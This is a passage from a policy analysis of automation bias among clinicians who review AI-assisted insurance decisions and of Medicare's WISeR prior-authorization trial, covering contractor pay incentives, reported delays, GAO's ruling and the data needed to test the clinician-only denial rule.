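One proposal is for the reviewer to record her own decision before she sees the software's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that this reduces over-reliance. It doesn't eliminate the problem, because the physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues all committed to an answer first, and many still abandoned a correct one. It's also unclear whether the order matters much for diagnosis. Everett and colleagues (2026) tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion in a randomised trial, and both improved on conventional resources, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). Deciding first does, however, create a record of how often the software changes the reviewer's mind. The main drawback is the time it takes her to work through every case herself.

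A reviewer could instead get a warning about which advice to distrust. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is good evidence that the warning helped, but the physicians may have deferred to the traffic light rather than thought more independently. The light could also be green for a wrong answer if all the models made the same mistake.

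Protected time is harder to assess. AHRQ notes that time pressure makes automation bias worse, which suggests that more time would help. But the doctors in the 2025 trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and still followed wrong advice, so time alone isn't enough. Protected time would also be expensive. Reviewing 300,000 denials takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each, or about 75 doctors working full-time for two months. An insurer that had to pay for this would probably issue fewer small denials, which might protect patients more than the reviews themselves.

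Hospitals and insurers can easily track how often reviewers disagree with the software. In *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, Pan, Liu and Liu recommend monitoring override rates and how clinicians bypass safeguards. They present their framework as a proposal based on existing literature rather than new data. However, naviHealth reportedly tracked disagreement against a 1% target, which managers allegedly used to discourage staff from departing from the algorithm. A hospital or insurer that tracks disagreement therefore needs to keep the figures away from anyone who could punish a reviewer for it.

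A low disagreement rate can mean either good software or careless review. Seeded errors help to tell them apart. Suppose a reviewer reverses 2% of the software's proposed refusals and catches 40 of 100 wrong refusals planted among them. If all her reversals are correct and the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, about 5% of the proposals are wrong, including 3% that she misses.

The mammogram study by Evans and colleagues shows that researchers can plant cases in a working hospital without disrupting it. Planted cases may also improve attention. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues, 2007), volunteers searched simulated baggage X-rays for weapons. Short bursts in which weapons were common, with feedback on each answer, helped them find more weapons when weapons became rare again. The volunteers weren't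 insurance doctors, but a reviewer who learns the same day that she approved a planted error has a reason to read the next case more carefully.

The institution must withdraw each planted refusal or prescription before it reaches a patient. It must also decide in advance what to do if reviewers miss most of them. If giving reviewers more time and better information doesn't help, it should treat the software as the decision-maker, check a sample of its decisions as it would for any system that acts alone, and stop telling patients that a doctor decided.

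## Medicare's trial of AI review with clinician-only denials

Several states let insurers' software approve treatment but require a clinician to decide any denial based on medical need. Medicare is testing much the same rule in a programme called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), which is due to run until the end of 2031. Since January 2026, private companies using AI have reviewed 13 types of treatment for traditional Medicare patients in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington.

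Traditional Medicare had rarely required prior authorization. For WISeR, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, chose treatments it considers prone to fraud or waste, such as epidural steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. CMS hoped technology would make approvals fast. Its *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) cites private Medicare Advantage plans that reported almost instant approvals where the coverage criteria were very clear.

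WISeR is a large real-world trial of the rule that only clinicians can deny requests. But Medicare also changed who reviews the requests and how it pays the reviewers, so it is hard to isolate the rule's effect.

### The path of a request

Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a doctor in Ohio who wants to give a patient an epidural injection can either request authorization first or treat the patient and then send the bill.

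If she requests authorization, she can send the request directly to the WISeR contractor or through the regional claims processor, a private insurer that handles Medicare's bills. The contractor first checks that the request is complete and belongs in the programme. If not, it dismisses the request without considering medical need, and she usually has to start again.

Otherwise, the contractor uses its software and clinicians to compare the request with Medicare's existing coverage criteria. If the request meets them, the contractor approves it for 120 days. If it doesn't seem to meet them, a clinician must review it and confirm this before the contractor can issue a "non-affirmation", the programme's term for a denial. The guide requires this review only for denials, so software can apparently approve requests alone. Cohere Health, the Texas contractor, says it uses its technology to automate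 approvals and never to deny care.

CMS expects a decision within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. The doctor's bill also needs a tracking number, which the claims processor can take another 24 to 36 hours to create.

After a denial, she can resubmit the request as often as she likes and ask to speak to a clinician with relevant expertise. She can't use Medicare's formal appeals process until she has treated the patient, sent the bill and had the claim denied, so there can be no formal appeal if the patient never gets the injection.

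If she treats first, the claims processor suspends payment and the contractor asks for the medical records. She has 45 days to send them. On this route, a clinician reviews every claim, including those Medicare ends up paying, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*.

### How the contractors earn money

Contractors receive a share of the money Medicare saves when it doesn't pay for a treatment, and they earn nothing for an approval. The table applies the guide's formula to one denial, using assumed figures for the cost of the treatment and the existing denial rate.

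| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Medicare's average spending on the treatment in that area | $1,000 |
| Minus 10%, the share of claims Medicare already denied as unnecessary in 2025 | $900 |
| The contractor's 25% share | $225 |
| The same share with the lowest quality score, which cuts it by 10% | $202.50 |

CMS argues that the payment rules discourage wrong denials. A contractor earns only one payment per patient and treatment, however many times the doctor resubmits, and it pays for the review of each resubmission. It loses the payment if the doctor resubmits successfully within 120 days or wins an appeal, and CMS takes back any money already paid.

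These rules work only when doctors persist. Suppose a contractor wrongly denies 100 requests and earns $225 for each denial that stands. Every clinician review costs it $50, including reviews of resubmissions, and approving the requests at the start would have cost nothing. If doctors get 40 of the denials overturned with one resubmission each, the contractor still makes $6,500. If they get 80 overturned, it loses $4,500, and it breaks even at about 64. Anything that makes resubmitting harder therefore makes wrong denials more profitable. Doctors in Washington asked their contractor why they had to send everything again, according to Virtix Health's *WISeR in Practice*. The company has since changed its portal to fill in resubmissions automatically.

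The quality score is a weak deterrent because a contractor that fell to the lowest band could recover the lost income with about 11% more paid denials. CMS can also withhold payment or remove a contractor from the programme, which is a much more serious threat.

This payment design weakens the earlier argument that paying a clinician makes each refusal more expensive. Under the assumed figures, a contractor that spends $50 on a review earns $225 if the denial stands.

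### The released records

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS in March for records about the programme. It published about 1,000 pages in September and more than 800 more in October. The records include status reports from the claims processors, complaints from doctors, and letters in which CMS challenged four of the six contractors. Hanson describes the letters in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

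| Contractor | Date of letter | Problem CMS raised |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 6 February | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | 20 February | Online portal still closed after an extension to 5 February |
| Zyter, Arizona | 27 February | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients |
| Virtix Health, Washington | 17 March | Blank or incomplete letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" |

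According to one status report, a request had gone unanswered for 83 days. That is an extreme case, but January figures for two contractors show that many other requests also missed the three-day limit.

EFF reports, citing a status report of 30 March, that two contractors together denied more than 20,000 requests in the programme's first three months. One of them, Virtix, denied more requests than it approved. *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) gives a smaller figure in its headline, 5,944 denials, which must cover fewer contractors or a shorter period. The number of patients denied may be lower than any of these figures, because a doctor can resubmit the same request several times.

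Virtix's denial rate is much higher than the 7.7% for Medicare Advantage in 2024, but the two rates cover different services. The Medicare Advantage figure includes every kind of service that needs authorization, while WISeR covers treatments that Medicare chose because it suspected misuse, so many of the denials may have been right. The letter to Virtix is better evidence of a problem, because it came from the agency that designed the programme and wants it to work. Even so, CMS was asking whether Virtix followed the programme's guidance, and hadn't found that patients lost care they needed.

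The records also show that about a month before the launch, one contractor, Innovaccer, told CMS that it hadn't fully tested its system and would approve every request automatically until it could review them properly. This is better for patients than leaving requests in a queue, although it does nothing to prevent waste. Doctors in Ohio still complained of long waits in March, and one reported waiting more than a month and a half for a tracking number, which doctors need to bill for a treatment even after it is approved.

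### Delay as a refusal

*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who drives two and a half hours to a clinic every three months for a spinal injection. In February he learned on arrival that he now needed approval first, and he had to come back about a month later. He eventually got his usual treatment, but he went without it for that month.

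In an April survey by the Washington State Hospital Association, 16 hospitals said that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two, Hanson reports. The hospitals were describing their own experience a few months after a difficult launch, so the survey doesn't show how long approval takes now or in other states. The reported delays are still worrying, because getting permission took at least twice as long as completing the procedure used to.

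CMS gave Congress a very different figure, saying that contractors were taking between one and about three days to decide, according to a June letter from 31 House Democrats published by the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026). The lawmakers argue that this counts only the contractor's decision, not the time until the doctor receives a tracking number. Requests that go through a claims processor can also take longer than 72 hours, as CMS acknowledges in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*.

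Resubmissions widen the gap between how long a contractor takes to respond and how long the patient waits. Suppose a contractor takes three days to review each request and denies the first two because a document is missing, and the clinic takes a week to find the document each time. When the contractor approves the third request, the patient has waited 23 days, but the contractor has met every deadline. Resubmissions can't explain all the delays, since contractors also missed deadlines, according to the status reports.

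WISeR is more lenient about delay than the Medicaid rules described earlier. According to its guide, CMS expects contractors to decide "typically" within three days. The guide's section on time limits doesn't turn a late answer into an approval or give the patient a right to appeal. Lateness lowers the contractor's quality score, which affects its pay only slightly. The clinician-only rule doesn't help a patient who is still waiting for a decision, because it applies to denials.

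A doctor who can't wait may treat the patient and submit the bill afterwards. But then she risks not being paid, and she may not be willing to take that risk for an expensive implant.

Delays would do more harm if the programme expanded to urgent care. EFF reports that in a June 2025 planning document, CMS listed air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans among the services it might add. Curry spent a month in pain because of a delayed injection, but cancer could advance during a delay that long.

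### The Government Accountability Office's conclusion

In May, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the notice that launched WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some Medicare claims. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) describes a transfer from the claims processors to the WISeR contractors, not from clinicians to AI. The processors still formally pay or deny each claim, but they must follow the contractor's decision.

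GAO considered whether CMS was legally required to submit the notice to Congress before it took effect. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes CMS, argued that the notice was only guidance, that the programme was voluntary and that Medicare's coverage rules hadn't changed. GAO disagreed. The companies volunteered, but doctors in the six states must either request authorization or have their claims reviewed before payment, which used to happen to only a small number of claims.

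GAO also thought the change could affect which claims Medicare pays, because the contractors use new technology and earn money by reducing spending. It noted that clinicians must make the final denials, and said the effects were still unclear.

A clinician-only rule determines who signs a denial, but the company still chooses the clinician, sets her workload and decides what the software shows her.

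### The replies

In its defence, CMS says that a licensed clinician reviews every denial, the coverage criteria are the same as before, and the agency audits contractors' decisions. The criteria are indeed the same, but wrong denials could still increase because reviewers can apply them more strictly or less accurately, and now apply them to many more requests.

Genzeon took "full responsibility" for its backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter said it had joined the programme about a month late and was meeting its deadlines by 28 February. It said its problems were technical and didn't affect clinical review. According to Hanson, the October release contains no written reply from Virtix or Innovaccer.

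The technical explanation is plausible for the unsent letters and closed portal, and such faults should become rarer. It is less convincing for Virtix's denial patterns, which concern the decisions themselves. Patients also gain nothing from a sound clinical review if the contractor doesn't send the result.

### What the records leave open about AI

The records are good evidence that the launch went badly and that contractors profit from denials, but very weak evidence about AI. A company using only human reviewers could also have opened its portal late and would have had the same financial reason to deny requests. EFF itself writes that little is known about the AI systems the contractors use.

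The published figures also don't show whether clinicians really decide. If a contractor denies 550 of 1,000 requests, its software may have proposed 700 denials and clinicians rejected 150, or it may have proposed 550 and clinicians signed them all. The denial rate would be the same, but the clinician-only rule would have prevented 150 denials in the first case and none in the second.

### Data that would test the rule

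The House Democrats asked CMS for much of the missing information, including the time from request to tracking number, the reasons for dismissals, and how often doctors overturn a denial. These figures would measure delay and give some idea of how many denials were wrong. But they did not ask how long clinicians spend on each denial or how often clinicians reject a denial the software proposed, the figures most relevant to the rule.

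The contractors could supply these from a log that recorded the software's proposal, the clinician's decision and how long she had the file open. CMS would then need independent doctors to check a random sample. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 denials, clinicians reject 50, and the independent doctors agree with 45 of those rejections. If they also judge that 105 of the remaining 950 denials were wrong, the software made 150 wrong proposals and the clinicians caught 30% of them. The rule would have prevented 45 wrong denials, but it would also have led to five wrong approvals and required 1,000 reviews.

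The log should also record how long approvals take with and without a clinician, since faster approval is the design's main promised benefit to patients. A contractor could test whether the software's proposal influences the clinician by hiding it from her in a random half of cases.

Simpler comparisons would be misleading. Each state has only one contractor, so a difference between two contractors might come from differences between the states' doctors or patients. Clinicians review every claim when doctors treat first, but only the denials when doctors ask first. Comparing these two routes would not isolate the effect of clinician review, because doctors choose the route and may ask first when they are unsure Medicare will pay.

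Denial rates from before and after July aren't comparable either, because contractors have begun to exempt doctors whose requests they nearly always approve. Suppose a contractor denies 300 of 1,000 requests, then exempts the doctors who made 400 of those requests and received 20 of the denials. If the other doctors make the same requests again, it will deny 280 of the remaining 600, and its denial rate will rise from 30% to 47% without any change in how it decides.

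The guide sets the exemption threshold at a 90% approval rate over at least 10 requests, but contractors may lower it. Virtix uses 80%, according to Virtix Health's *WISeR Model*. The lower threshold counts somewhat in the company's favour, because it can't earn money from denying an exempt doctor's requests. The exemption also lets care go ahead without prior review. Contractors may ask an exempt doctor for records on at most 10 claims a year, and 10 claims without an error are compatible with an error rate as high as 26%.

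### Legal and budget status

WISeR is still running. EFF is suing for records and hasn't asked the court to stop the programme, according to Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*. GAO's conclusion didn't stop the programme either, but it allowed members of Congress to use a special procedure for repealing agency rules, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. In July, the Senate voted 46–50 along party lines against taking up a repeal.

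Some Republicans also oppose WISeR. In June, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have banned federal funding for WISeR or any similar programme in traditional Medicare. The bill stalled, and Congress passed a stopgap law that left WISeR in place. That law expires on 11 December 2026, so opponents can try again to cut off WISeR's funding in the next spending bill. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January.
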